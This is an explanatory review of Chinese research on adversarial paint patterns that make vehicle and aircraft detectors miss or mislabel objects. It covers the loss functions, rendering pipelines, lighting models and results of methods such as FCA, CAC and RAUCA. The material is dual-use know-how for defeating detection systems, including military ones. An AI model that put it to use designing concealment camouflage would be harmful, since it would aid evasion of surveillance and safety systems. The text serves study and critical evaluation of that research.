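# Physical adversarial camouflage against vehicle and aircraft detectors in Chinese research

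## How detectors find vehicles and how a painted pattern can mislead them

Physical adversarial camouflage is a computer-generated colour pattern that makes image-recognition software fail to recognise the real object carrying it. The pattern may be a coat of paint, a wrap or a printed sheet. Unlike traditional camouflage, which matches an object to its background so that people overlook it, adversarial camouflage targets a trained model and may look gaudy to a person. Chinese universities, military academies and defence companies publish research on such patterns for cars, armoured vehicles and aircraft. These patterns usually target an object detector, a program that draws a box around each object in an image and labels it.

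### What a detector reports

For each image, a detector produces a list of boxes, each with a position and size, a class such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. An attacker has to deal with all of these outputs at once. According to Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), this makes a detector harder to mislead than a classifier, a simpler kind of model that gives a whole image a single label. Their survey, *Review of physical adversarial attacks against visual deep learning models*, comes from Beihang University in Beijing and covers 114 papers.

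Detectors come in two families, one-stage and two-stage. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO ("you only look once") series, predict boxes and classes in a single pass and run fast. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that might contain an object, then refine and classify them, which takes longer but tends to be more accurate.

A photograph of one parked car can yield thousands of candidate boxes, many of which overlap almost completely, so the software filters them. It drops every box that scores below a confidence threshold the user sets. It also removes duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression. In this step, it keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes boxes of the same class that overlap it heavily, and repeats the process with the highest-scoring box still left. The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they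 cover.

In an invented example, the threshold is 0.25 and an unpainted car scores 0.90. One paint scheme lowers the score to 0.30, and the detector still reports the car. Another lowers it to 0.20, and the detector no longer reports the car. A user would notice only the drop from 0.30 to 0.20, although the drop from 0.90 to 0.30 is six times as large. The result also depends on the threshold, which the camouflage designer does not control. An operator who sets it at 0.15 finds the car under both paint schemes but gets more false alarms.

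Duplicate removal adds a complication. The box that scored 0.90 was only the best of several on the same car. If paint pushes that box down to 0.20 but leaves a neighbour at 0.40, the neighbour now survives the filtering and the detector reports the car anyway. A pattern that hides a vehicle has to suppress every usable box on it. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues, who made stop signs disappear in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), built this requirement into their calculation. As Peng and colleagues write it, the quantity to minimise is

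$$J_d(x, y) = \max_{b \in B} \Pr(b, y, f(x))$$

where $x$ is the image, $f(x)$ the detector's output, $B$ the set of boxes and $y$ the class to hide. The attacker looks for the pattern that makes even the highest-scoring box score low. Two-stage detectors offer another point of attack, because an object that gets no proposed region never reaches the classifying step. In 2020 a team led from Sun Yat-sen University, in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, computed patterns that interfere with both stages together.

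### Why an altered image can fool a trained model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a trained model get it wrong. Peng and colleagues trace the term to work from 2014 on image classifiers, in which changes too small for a person to notice produced absurd labels. Training adjusts a model's parameters to make its error, called the "loss", as small as possible, whereas the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to make the same loss as large as possible.

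Researchers do not agree on why this works so well. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, describe several possible explanations. One is that many small changes to the input add up. If a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results, shifting every value slightly in the direction that raises the total can change the total a lot. In the paper's toy example, a shift of 0.5 in each value raises the model's probability for a class from 12% to 82%. An image has so many pixels that each can change very little. A competing explanation is that training sets leave out some of the features that later appear in the model's inputs.

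Tiny changes are of little use on a real car because camera noise, weather and printing errors obscure them, and an attacker normally has no access to the data between the camera and the model. Physical patterns are therefore large and plainly visible, and their designers put much of their effort into making them work when photographed outdoors.

How much the designer knows about the target model matters a great deal. In a white-box attack the designer can see its inner workings, including its structure and weights, and can calculate directly which change in colour lowers the score. In a black-box attack the designer cannot. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, describe the usual way round this: collect the target's answers to many images, train a substitute model on them, and attack the substitute. The hope is that the pattern will transfer,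 meaning that it will also work on models that its designer did not use in computing it. (Some of the vocabulary is unsettled. Guesmi and colleagues call transfer attacks "grey-box", whereas Wei and colleagues keep that label for an attacker who knows a model's structure but not its parameters.)

A pattern computed against one detector usually works less well against another. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Example Generation Method Based on Style Transfer*, computed patches against YOLOv5 and reported an attack success rate of 84.07% on it and 67.65% on Faster R-CNN. That drop is fairly small, but the method was presented as one that generalises well. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Transferable Adversarial Patch Generation Method for Object Detection*, still describe transfer between detectors as markedly limited under existing methods, most of which give each detector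 a fixed weight during the computation. This is a central difficulty for any military use, since an attacker is unlikely to have access to the other side's detector.

### From flat patches to whole-surface textures

The first physical attacks on detectors used flat objects. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern of limited size, computed to mislead a model and placed on or near an object. Stop signs suited this approach because they are flat and face the traffic that needs to read them.

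A camera may see a vehicle from any side. Suppose a square patch on a car door works when the camera looks at it straight on. As the camera moves round by an angle $\theta$, the patch's apparent width shrinks in proportion to $\cos\theta$. At 60 degrees the patch looks half as wide but just as tall, so the model receives a squeezed version of the pattern. At 90 degrees the patch is edge-on and can't be seen, and beyond that the car's own body blocks it. Curved panels distort the pattern further. Peng and colleagues add that methods for computing flat patterns usually don't fully account for changes in viewpoint, lighting and creases in the surface.

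Putting several patches on the car helps less than one might expect. Duan, He and colleagues (2024), in *针对图像分类的鲁棒物理域对抗伪装* ("Robust physical adversarial camouflages for image classifiers"), compared a texture made by joining patches with one computed as a single covering for the whole object. In a simulated 3D scene, the single covering had an average success rate more than 25% higher. This supports the geometrical argument, but the study attacked classifiers, which don't output bounding boxes, so it didn't measure how well a vehicle would hide from a detector.

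Adversarial camouflage, in the strict sense, is a computed texture that covers most or all of an object's surface and is meant to work from many viewpoints. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) credits *CAMOU*, by Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues (2019), with the first physical vehicle camouflage, although its experiments took place in a simulator. The researchers rendered a detailed 3D car in a photorealistic game engine. The engine produced an image from each pattern but provided no usable gradient to show how a change in the paint would alter the detector's score.

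Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the simulator and detector. Given a camouflage pattern, the network predicted the score the detector would give the painted car. The researchers then searched for the pattern with the lowest predicted score, ran new patterns through the real simulator, used the results to improve the network, and searched again. They reported that the camouflage hid a vehicle in many of their test cases and also worked in other environments, on other vehicles and against other detectors.

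Others soon tried to do without the imitation network. Wu and colleagues, in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020), enlarged and repeated small blocks of colour to make a mosaic and searched directly among the possible mosaics, again without access to the detector's weights. *FCA* (2021), a Chinese paper on full-coverage vehicle textures, criticised both approaches on the grounds that a small pattern repeated across the bodywork is still essentially a patch and may fail at many angles and at long range. The description of the patterns is fair, but the predicted failures are in some tension with the generalisation that Zhang and colleagues reported. Later designers mostly agreed with *FCA*. *RAUCA*, a vehicle-camouflage paper from 2024, describes covering the entire surface as the preferred approach in current methods, and attributes the best results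 to rendering software that supplies the gradient *CAMOU* had to approximate.

### What counts as success

In papers in this field, "attacking", "fooling" or "evading" a detector can refer to different results. The detector may not report the vehicle at all. It may draw an accurate box around the vehicle but give it the wrong class. Or it may report the vehicle correctly but with a lower score, like the car at 0.30 above. Only the first result conceals the vehicle in the everyday sense. If the software labels a tank as a lorry, it still draws a box around it, and a human analyst may well check what the box contains.

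Designers do aim at different ones. In *Towards a physical-world adversarial patch for blinding object detection models*, researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology and partner institutions set out to make objects of a chosen class invisible to the detector. *Learning Coated Adversarial Camouflages for Object Detectors* (2021) has the opposite aim, a vehicle that detectors label as some other object, chosen in advance, from any viewpoint. Suryanto and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, drew the distinction explicitly. They minimised the scores of all valid classes, so that a car which ceased to be a "car" would not simply come back as a "truck". (Peng and colleagues also list false alarms, where a pattern makes a detector report something that is not there. That is closer to a decoy than to camouflage.)

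The common metrics blur these results in different ways. The miss rate is the share of real objects that the detector fails to report. Suppose, to invent some numbers again, that a detector finds an unpainted car in 95 of 100 images and the same car, painted, in 38. The miss rate rises from 5% to 62%. The attack success rate corrects for cars that the detector would have missed anyway. Peng and colleagues define it, for a classifier, as

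$$\mathrm{ASR} = 1 - \frac{R_{adv}}{R}$$

where $R$ is the recall, the share of objects recognised correctly, without the attack and $R_{adv}$ the recall with it. Applied to the invented detector this gives 1 − 0.38/0.95, or 60%. Now suppose that in 20 of the 62 failures the detector drew a perfectly good box and wrote "truck" on it. Both figures stay the same if the evaluator counts only the class "car". For anyone searching for vehicles of any kind, the painted car escaped in 42 images.

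AP50 is average precision at 50% overlap. To calculate it, an evaluator ranks all the boxes for a class from the highest score to the lowest and counts a box as correct if it overlaps a real object by at least half, with each object counted once. At each step down the list, the evaluator records the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (here, the share of real objects found so far). AP50 is the average precision across all levels of recall, from 0 to 100%.

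AP50 depends on how detections are ranked, so it can change independently of what a user would see. For example, a detector might score two cars at 0.90 and 0.85 and mistake a shed for a car at 0.40. Both cars rank above the shed, so AP50 is 100%. If paint lowers the cars' scores to 0.35 and 0.30, the shed ranks first and AP50 falls to 67% under the usual convention, which uses, for each level of recall, the best precision at that level or higher. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector still reports both cars. Conversely, if paint lowers both cars to 0.20 and there is no shed, a user at the same threshold misses both cars, but AP50 stays at 100% because evaluators normally keep boxes that score well below a working threshold. A large fall in AP50 is good evidence that a pattern disturbs a detector, but it doesn't by itself show how many vehicles the detector missed.

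### Where researchers test the patterns

The setting of a test matters as much as its metric. Wei and colleagues divide a physical attack into four steps: computing the pattern, manufacturing it, photographing it with a real sensor, and running the model on the resulting image. Many experiments complete only some of these steps.

Most studies start with digital or simulated images, and many go no further. Some researchers edit real photographs, as in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), which used both ground-level and overhead pictures. More often, they render a textured 3D car in a simulator such as CARLA, an open-source program made for research on self-driving cars. Peng and colleagues explain that painting cars is expensive and that it is very hard to photograph two competing patterns outdoors under identical light and weather.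 However, they regard simulation as a supplement to real tests, because it is hard to measure how much a simulated scene differs from a real one.

The next stage is a scale model, either 3D-printed or covered with a printed texture. A real printer produces the colours and a real camera takes the picture, though usually at short range and of a small object. Duan and colleagues reached an average success rate of about 66% with 3D-printed models, again against classifiers. Testing on full-size vehicles is the most demanding stage and the one researchers most often skip. Geng and Deng (2023), in *An Adversarial Patch Attack for Vehicle Detectors in the Physical World*, criticised some earlier studies of vehicle patches for testing only digitally. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) still found that existing camouflage methods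 performed poorly on physical objects. It attributed this partly to insufficiently realistic training images and partly to the lack of a proper way to apply the computed texture to a vehicle.

The Chinese institutions working on these problems include state key laboratories, defence companies, army academies such as the Army Engineering University, and universities such as Sun Yat-sen, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical.

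## Computing a texture for a whole vehicle

Researchers compute a camouflage texture much as they train a neural network, by repeatedly calculating and making small changes that help. A program draws a painted car, a detector scores the picture, and the program adjusts the paint to lower the next score. The Full-coverage Camouflage Attack (FCA) follows this cycle. A team from Zhejiang University and the Chinese Academy of Military Science presented it in *FCA* at the AI conference AAAI in 2022, and later papers have often used it as a baseline.

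### Drawing the painted car

The calculation starts from a 3D model of a car. The model's mesh, $M$, describes the shape of the surface as a large number of small flat faces, usually triangles. Its texture, $T$, holds the colours of those faces as red, green and blue values between 0 and 1. The mesh stays the same throughout, and the program alters only the texture. The camera parameters, $\theta$, give the distance, height and direction of a virtual camera. A renderer, $R$, turns all three into a picture of the car:

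$$O = R(M, T, \theta)$$

*CAMOU* had to approximate the gradient, but FCA uses a differentiable renderer, which draws the model and can also calculate how each point of the texture affects the result. This makes the images less realistic, because differentiable renderers replace much of the physics of light with simpler arithmetic, as *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* explains. Suryanto and colleagues identify FCA's renderer as the Neural Mesh Renderer, an older program that can't reproduce shadows or reflections.

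FCA also attaches its colours directly to the faces of the mesh, whereas some other methods paint a flat map and wrap it round the car. This choice affects how much detail the pattern can hold. In two related methods that also colour faces directly, every face gets the same number of colour samples whatever its size (36 in one method, one in the other), so a large triangle on a door carries no more detail than a tiny one on a wing mirror.

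The renderer draws only the car, so the program has to paste it into a scene:

$$I = m \odot O + (1 - m) \odot B$$

Here $B$ is a background picture, which FCA takes from a simulated town in CARLA. The mask $m$ is 1 for pixels on the car and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The detector then receives the finished picture $I$. Because the car is pasted onto the background, the light on it may not match the light in the street.

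### What the loss measures

FCA computes its texture against YOLOv3, a one-stage detector from 2018, with full access to its weights. An attacker can either raise the detector's error or lower some measure of its success, and the two come to the same thing. FCA's final formula does the latter. In outline, the program looks for the texture that solves

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta, B}\big[\, a\,L_{obj} + b\,L_{IoU} + c\,L_{cls} \,\big] + d\,L_{smooth}$$

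where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over camera positions and backgrounds, and $a$ to $d$ are weights that set how much each term counts.

The first three terms correspond to three of YOLOv3's outputs for a box. $L_{obj}$ measures objectness, the detector's confidence that the box contains an object of any kind. $L_{IoU}$ measures how well the predicted box overlaps the car's true position, using intersection over union (IoU), the same overlap measure that duplicate removal uses. $L_{cls}$ measures the score for the class "car".

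The project page for *FCA* shows the effect of each of these terms when used separately. The objectness term removes the car from the list of detections, the overlap term suppresses the box around the car, and the class term makes the detector classify the car as something else.

The objectness term matters most for hiding a vehicle because YOLOv3 scores each detection by multiplying objectness by the class score. Suppose both are 0.95 for an unpainted car, so the detection scores 0.90. If paint cuts the objectness to 0.20, no class can score above 0.20, and a detector with a threshold of 0.25 discards the box. If paint instead cuts the "car" score to 0.20 but leaves the objectness at 0.95, and the "truck" score rises to 0.75, the detector still reports the vehicle, as a truck with a score of 0.71.

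In practice the terms overlap a good deal. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, which presents the PAV-Camou method, reports separate tests of a box-confidence term and a class term against Faster R-CNN in simulation. The attack success rate was 90.7% with the box-confidence term and 89.8% with the class term. At least for that detector, a texture that lowers a car's class score seems to lower its box confidence too.

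The last term, $L_{smooth}$, depends only on the texture. Its usual form adds up the squared differences between neighbouring colours:

$$L_{smooth} = \sum_{(p,\,q)} (T_p - T_q)^2$$

The sum counts each pair of adjacent texture points, $p$ and $q$, once. A jump from 0.2 to 0.8 between two neighbours adds 0.36 to the smoothness term, while the same change in three equal steps adds 3 × 0.04, or 0.12. The term therefore penalises fine speckle, which a camera would blur anyway, more than patches and gradual transitions. This smoothing may weaken the attack only slightly or not at all. Suryanto and colleagues found that a smoothness term slightly strengthened the pattern in their method, lowering YOLOv3's AP50 from 22.48% to 20.21%.

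### How one update changes the paint

Both the renderer and the detector are long chains of arithmetic, and the program can work backwards through them. It calculates how each pixel affects the loss, then how each texture colour affects each pixel, and multiplies the results:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial I} \cdot \frac{\partial I}{\partial O} \cdot \frac{\partial O}{\partial T}$$

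The middle factor is the mask, so background pixels contribute nothing to the gradient. The gradient lists, for every colour value in the texture, how steeply the loss would rise if that value increased. In the simplest update, the program subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, $T \leftarrow T - \eta\,\partial L/\partial T$, and keeps the colours between 0 and 1.

Take one point on a car's front wing that is visible both from the front and from the side. Its green value is 0.50, the step size $\eta$ is 0.1, and the program averages the gradients from two pictures. (All these numbers are invented.) In the front view the gradient at this point is +0.6, and in the side view it is +0.2. Less green would lower the loss in both pictures. The average is 0.4, so the new value is

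$$0.50 - 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.46$$

Multiplying each gradient by the change of −0.04 gives an estimated fall in the loss of 0.024 in the front view and 0.008 in the side view.

Now suppose the gradient in the side view is −0.5, so more green would help there. The average gradient drops to 0.05, and the green value moves only to 0.495, whereas the front view alone would have moved it to 0.44 and the side view alone to 0.55. The update lowers the loss from the front by about 0.003 and raises it from the side by about 0.0025, so it achieves almost nothing overall. With gradients of +0.6 and −0.6, the green value would not change at all, even though the point's colour strongly affects the loss in both views.

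In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) identify this cancellation as a weakness of existing methods, including FCA. They also describe the reverse problem, in which similar views repeat one another. Suppose three of the four pictures in a batch come from almost the same spot in front of the car, each with a gradient of +0.6, and the fourth comes from the side with a gradient of −0.6. The average is +0.3 and the green value goes to 0.47, which suits the front view and harms the side view. The average favours the front view because the batch contains more pictures like it, but their share of the batch may not match how often a real camera would photograph the car from there.

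A conflict at a single point may do little harm, since a texture has many other points and some of them can lower the loss in both views. But Liang and colleagues point out that each step usually changes only the texture points that the renderer sampled for the current pictures, and that a distant car supplies few samples because it covers few pixels.

The program therefore repeats the update with many camera positions and backgrounds, an averaging method called "expectation over transformation" (EOT). *CAMOU* had used the same idea in a different setting. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how CAMOU's designers moved the camera around the simulator so that the averaging covered complicated 3D changes without needing equations for them. The designer must also choose the starting colours, because each update makes only small changes to the current texture. FCA's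 designers tried a basic texture, random colours and all zeros.

### How FCA performed in simulation

*FCA* reported that its texture outperformed earlier methods and also worked in other environments, on other vehicles and against other detectors. The examples on its project page show the car at three simulated distances, at camera elevations from 0 to 50 degrees, and partly hidden behind obstacles. The tests included YOLOv3 and three older detectors, SSD, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. The results show how early whole-vehicle textures compared with one another, but give little indication of how those textures would perform against current detectors.

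FCA's original results look weaker after later tests. Suryanto and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same simulated town and the same car, an Audi e-tron, and measured YOLOv3's AP50 for the FCA texture in two renderers. It was 52.05% in FCA's own renderer and 92.28% in Unreal Engine 4, the more realistic engine that CARLA runs on, where an unpainted car scored 99.57%. Changing the rendering software had removed most of the effect before anyone printed or photographed the texture. They attribute this to reflections on the metallic bodywork, which covered much of the pattern and which FCA's renderer could not draw.

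Their wider test, with more varied camera positions, included a random pattern as a control, since any strange paint scheme may confuse a detector trained mostly on ordinary cars. Overall, FCA did no better than the random pattern. On YOLOv3, AP50 was 76.92% with FCA and 70.01% with the random pattern, so the random pattern disturbed the detector more. The corresponding figures were 76.35% and 79.01% on SSD, 74.09% and 74.41% on Faster R-CNN, and 80.27% and 69.09% on Mask R-CNN. These researchers were promoting a competing method, which lowered AP50 on YOLOv3 to 19.52%, so they had an interest in weak baselines. Still, FCA's weaker results in a different renderer are consistent with what its own renderer is known to leave out.

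High camera angles also complicate evaluation. The PAV-Camou paper tested the pretrained detector used in FCA on a public set of simulated car images. Once the camera rose above about 45 degrees, the detector often failed on unpainted cars as well. From directly above, at a confidence threshold of 0.9, it labelled the car a "cell phone". Ordinary training photographs contain few cars seen from above, so some failures at steep angles are not caused by the paint. The attack success rate corrects for these failures, but a simple count of missed cars does not.

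### CAC: changing the label instead of removing the box

Coated Adversarial Camouflage, or CAC, also computes a covering for the whole body through a differentiable renderer, but is otherwise mostly different. *Learning Coated Adversarial Camouflages for Object Detectors*, published at the IJCAI conference in 2022, comes mainly from two institutions of the People's Liberation Army, the Army Military Transportation University and the Army Engineering University. The researchers chose "person" as the false label in their main experiments, arguing that a false person or stop sign is more dangerous for a self-driving car than a random mistake.

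CAC works against Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector from 2015, and aims at its second stage. In every round, the program renders the car and lets the first stage propose its regions. It removes the duplicates, keeps the 300 highest-ranked proposals and holds their positions fixed. It then adjusts the texture so that the second stage will label all of them "person". With $e$ for the conditions of a picture (view, distance, light, background, noise and printing errors), the program solves

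$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(f(x, p_i),\, y^*\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the rendered picture, $p_i$ is one of the $n$ proposals and $y^*$ is the chosen label. The loss $J$ is the cross-entropy, which in this case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the detector gives to "person".

The logarithm gives the most weight to the proposals where the attack is failing. Suppose three proposals on a car have "person" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. Their losses are about 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61, so the third accounts for 85% of the total. A texture that fooled the detector on two boxes but not the third would still have a high loss, which is useful because a single "car" box is enough to detect the vehicle.

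Attacking 300 overlapping proposals also gives the calculation many cropped and shifted versions of every picture, because each box frames the car slightly differently. The designers expected this to stop the texture from relying on quirks of one detector. In their test, raising the number of proposals from 50 to 300 lowered average precision on three versions of Faster R-CNN that they had not used in the calculation. This supports their expectation only partly, because all three versions shared one feature-extracting network and differed only in their training data.

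CAC and FCA are designed to produce different outcomes. FCA lowers objectness and box overlap along with the class score, ideally removing the box. CAC is not designed to stop the first stage from proposing the vehicle, and its ideal result is a box confidently labelled "person". The CAC paper mentions hiding an object as another possible aim, but its main experiments concern the label. For concealment, this distinction matters more than any difference in the equations, because a mislabelled vehicle still has a box around it.

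### What CAC's tests measured

The designers built a city scene in Unity, another game engine, and placed a jeep in it, which they covered with nine textures in turn. They left the wheels, windows and lights unpainted. For each texture they rendered 400 pictures, half in bright light and half in dim light, with the camera placed freely in a dome-shaped space around the vehicle. They computed the texture against Faster R-CNN with an Inception-v2 backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. They then tested it on other versions of Faster R-CNN and on two one-stage detectors.

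AP50 in percent, averaged over both light levels, from *Learning Coated Adversarial Camouflages for Object Detectors*; an asterisk marks the detector against which the designers computed the texture:

| Detector | Original paint | Random pattern | *CAMOU* | CAC | CAC, side views only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-v2 | 100 | 91 | 55 | 6* | 8* |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 97 | 85 | 52 | 14 | 22 |
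| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 98 | 91 | 69 | 53 | 85 |
| YOLOv3 | 100 | 80 | 28* | 23 | 29 |
| YOLOv5 | 100 | 89 | 64 | 49 | 67 |

Unlike FCA in the Korean re-test, CAC clearly beat the random pattern on every detector. On YOLOv3 it did slightly better than *CAMOU*, although the experimenters had computed the *CAMOU* texture, but not the CAC texture, against YOLOv3. Transfer was uneven, however, even among the three of the five detectors that share the Faster R-CNN design. AP50 on those three ranged from 6% to 53% depending on the backbone, so a designer who knew only that an opponent used Faster R-CNN could predict little about how well the texture would work.

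The last column is relevant to the paper's claim that CAC works from any viewpoint. For the ResNet-101 version, AP50 was 53% over all views but 85% from the side, where a random pattern might do almost as well. The paper attributes the higher side-view score to the wheels, which carry no camouflage and are prominent from that angle. To check this, the researchers made attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a model's decision. On the painted jeep, the highlighted areas moved from the body to the wheels. The maps came from only one model, but the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that the camouflage would be less effective on any vehicle whose running gear has to stay bare.

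The evaluators accepted "car" and "truck" as correct labels and ignored boxes with a confidence below 0.3. An AP50 of 6% therefore means that the detector rarely reported a car or truck at a normal working threshold, though it may still have reported something else. The paper states that the "person" label carried over to the other detectors too, and attributes this to their similar training data. Many of the pictures that count as successes in the table must then show a jeep with a box around it. The paper doesn't separately report how many pictures had no box at all, which is what someone interested in concealment would want to know.

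### FCA and CAC in the same test

The two original papers used different scenes, vehicles and detectors, so their figures aren't directly comparable. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* compares both methods on a simulated Chevrolet Impala in CARLA, using 704 test pictures from eight locations held out of the training set. The camera stayed at elevations of 45 degrees or less, which avoids the trouble with views from above. The paper tests each method twice, first on the limited areas of bodywork that it uses for every pattern, and then over the full body.

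The figures are precision for the class "car" at 50% overlap, in percent, and lower values mean more disruption. An asterisk again marks the detector against which the texture was aimed:

| Detector | Original paint | Random, part | FCA, part | FCA, full | CAC, part | CAC, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 87.4 | 75.4 | 72.6 | 73.0 | 59.3* | 34.1* |
| YOLOv3 | 83.9 | 75.7 | 77.9* | 68.2* | 68.0 | 38.1 |
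| SSD | 89.3 | 87.3 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 77.8 | 60.7 |
| DETR | 89.3 | 44.1 | 22.4 | 33.3 | 19.1 | 4.3 |
| DINO | 87.4 | 70.6 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 56.5 | 32.4 |
| DDQ | 87.6 | 80.2 | 76.4 | 83.1 | 76.1 | 69.4 |

Full-body CAC had the strongest effect on all six detectors, beating FCA even on YOLOv3, the detector FCA targets. Partial-body FCA did somewhat better than the random pattern on five detectors but slightly worse on YOLOv3. The ranking of these two depends on the metric, since FCA had the higher attack success rate, 37.0% against 28.5% for the random pattern. Together with the Korean result, these figures give FCA at best a small advantage over arbitrary paint.

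Painting more of the car made CAC more effective on every detector tested. It also made FCA more effective on YOLOv3 and slightly more on SSD, but less effective on the other four detectors. Full coverage therefore does not guarantee a better result. The texture format may explain part of the difference between the methods, since CAC paints a flat map and FCA colours the faces of the mesh, but none of these tests varied the format alone.

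DETR, DINO and DDQ belong to a newer family of detectors than YOLOv3. A random pattern on part of the car, not computed against any detector, cut DETR's precision from 89.3% to 44.1%. Some of the apparent transfer to DETR must therefore come from its difficulty with unusual paint, which is a reason for caution in interpreting any large drop. These testers, too, were promoting their own method, PAV-Camou, which cut Faster R-CNN's precision to 9.1%.

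### Adv-Camou, the version for image classifiers

Adv-Camou, whose lead author, Yexin Duan, was also the lead author of CAC, applies almost the same rendering loop to image classifiers. Classifiers don't draw boxes, so there are no proposals to sum over. Instead, the program takes a weighted sum of four classifiers' raw scores for each class and pushes the combined score towards a chosen label. The four are combined because a texture that fools them all is expected to be more likely to fool a fifth. During the calculation, the program also randomly turns the car to face any direction, changes the background colour, and varies the brightness, which may halve or double.

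The target labels were "tractor" and "traffic light", and the researchers rendered 240 pictures for each texture in their Unity scene. In bright light, Inception-v3, one of the four models used in the calculation, classified the jeep as a tractor in 89.2% of pictures with the tractor texture, but as a traffic light in only 31.7% of those with the traffic-light texture. The tractor label was probably easier to produce because a jeep has wheels like a tractor's. In a separate trial, the researchers submitted 100 pictures to Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service whose model they could not inspect, and it labelled 42 of them as a tractor.

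Lighting affected the success rate as much as the target label did. With the tractor texture, DenseNet-169, which was not used to compute the texture, classified the vehicle as a tractor in 71.7% of bright pictures and 15.8% of dark ones. The traffic-light texture often worked better in dark scenes. On Xception-71, another model not used in the computation, its success rate was 21.7% in bright scenes and 58.3% in dark ones. Duan and colleagues looked for the cause in the classifiers' training photographs, where nearly all the tractors appear in daylight and many of the traffic lights appear at dusk or at night.

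## Accounting for light, weather, distance and viewpoint

The dark scenes in the Adv-Camou tests and FCA's failure in a second renderer both suggest that a texture tends to work best under the conditions used to compute it. Later researchers traced this to faults in the lighting, the fit between texture and bodywork, and the way pictures from different distances and angles change the paint. Several Chinese teams have worked on these faults, mostly computing textures against YOLOv3 and testing them in CARLA.

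### Adding light and weather to the paint

FCA lights the car separately from its background, so it designs camouflage for a clear, well-lit car even when the street around it is foggy. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) presents an extended version of RAUCA (Robust and Accurate UV-map-based Camouflage Attack) that copies the missing light from the simulator. The method comes from the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen.

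The program starts from a CARLA picture of a plain white car in the chosen scene. A neural network, the environment feature extractor, turns this picture into two maps of light, $E_1$ and $E_2$. The differentiable renderer draws the same car from the same angle with the current texture, giving a flatly lit picture $N$. The program then combines them pixel by pixel:

$$X = E_1 \odot N + E_2$$

In an invented example, two neighbouring patches of paint have brightness 0.80 and 0.20, and fog multiplies brightness by 0.3 and adds 0.5 of haze. The patches then appear at 0.74 and 0.56, so the contrast between them shrinks from 0.60 to 0.18. The gradient for that part of the car is also multiplied by 0.3, so the calculation now accounts for how little of the pattern gets through the fog.

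To train the network, the researchers compare its results with CARLA's own pictures of the car in other colours, at the same place and from the same angle. They give more weight to errors on cars that fill a small part of the picture, because these errors would otherwise hardly count. They then calculate the texture using 32,768 pictures in 16 kinds of weather, which combine four sun heights with four fog densities.

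RAUCA's loss also differs from FCA's. For each box, it multiplies the overlap with the real car, the class score and the objectness, and it penalises only the box with the highest product. A box on another car in the street has no overlap with the target, so its product is zero and the loss ignores it.

The ablations, tests that remove or replace one component at a time, suggest that the lighting network matters a great deal. AP50 averaged over six detectors was 20.1% with the old renderer and 9.1% with the network added. The effect of the weather pictures is harder to isolate. The average was 23.3% after training in a single kind of weather, about 17% after training in 16 kinds, and 8.2% with an improved set of pictures. But the improved set also had more varied camera positions and replaced the car-paint material with one resembling a sticker, so only the first drop, of about six points,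 can be attributed to weather alone. Removing smoothing raised the average from 8.2% to 16.0%, so smoothing helped more here than in Suryanto and colleagues' test.

Zhou and colleagues also tested 16 kinds of weather that the calculation had not included, such as rain. The average was 8.4%, almost the same as in the weather it had included, compared with 72.9% for an unpainted car, 59.1% for a random pattern, 44.6% for FCA and 23.0% for *ACTIVE*. This is good evidence that the texture did not depend on particular weather settings. But the same simulator rendered both sets, so any systematic error in its fog or rain would appear in both.

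The network has to be trained on each new vehicle's shape, which took 73,728 pictures for the main test car, an Audi e-tron. A network already trained on simple solids, three cars and a boat needed 5 training rounds instead of 26 for a small Audi, and 24 instead of 132 for an aeroplane. With the adapted networks, the method lowered average AP50 from 62.2% to 18.8% on a Nissan Patrol and from 94.9% to 15.5% on the aeroplane.

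Li, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, replace the lighting network with lamps placed inside the differentiable renderer. Their method, the Flexible Physical-camouflage Attack (FPA), comes mainly from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. For each picture, the program randomly picks a type of light, a brightness and a surface reflectivity, then calculates the shading from the car's 3D shape. This takes far less data. A version computed with 20 background pictures scored 10.4% on YOLOv5, against 8.8% for the version that used the full set. However, the random lamps may not match the light in the background, and FPA's shading formula does not by itself cast shadows from one part of the car onto another.

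### Fitting the texture to the bodywork

*ACTIVE* repeats a square pattern and projects it onto the car. Zhou and colleagues object that the projection used in the calculation differs from the one used in the finished scene, so a patch of colour may land in a different place from where it worked. A UV map, the kind of flat texture that CAC uses, avoids this problem because each of its points has a fixed place on the 3D surface.

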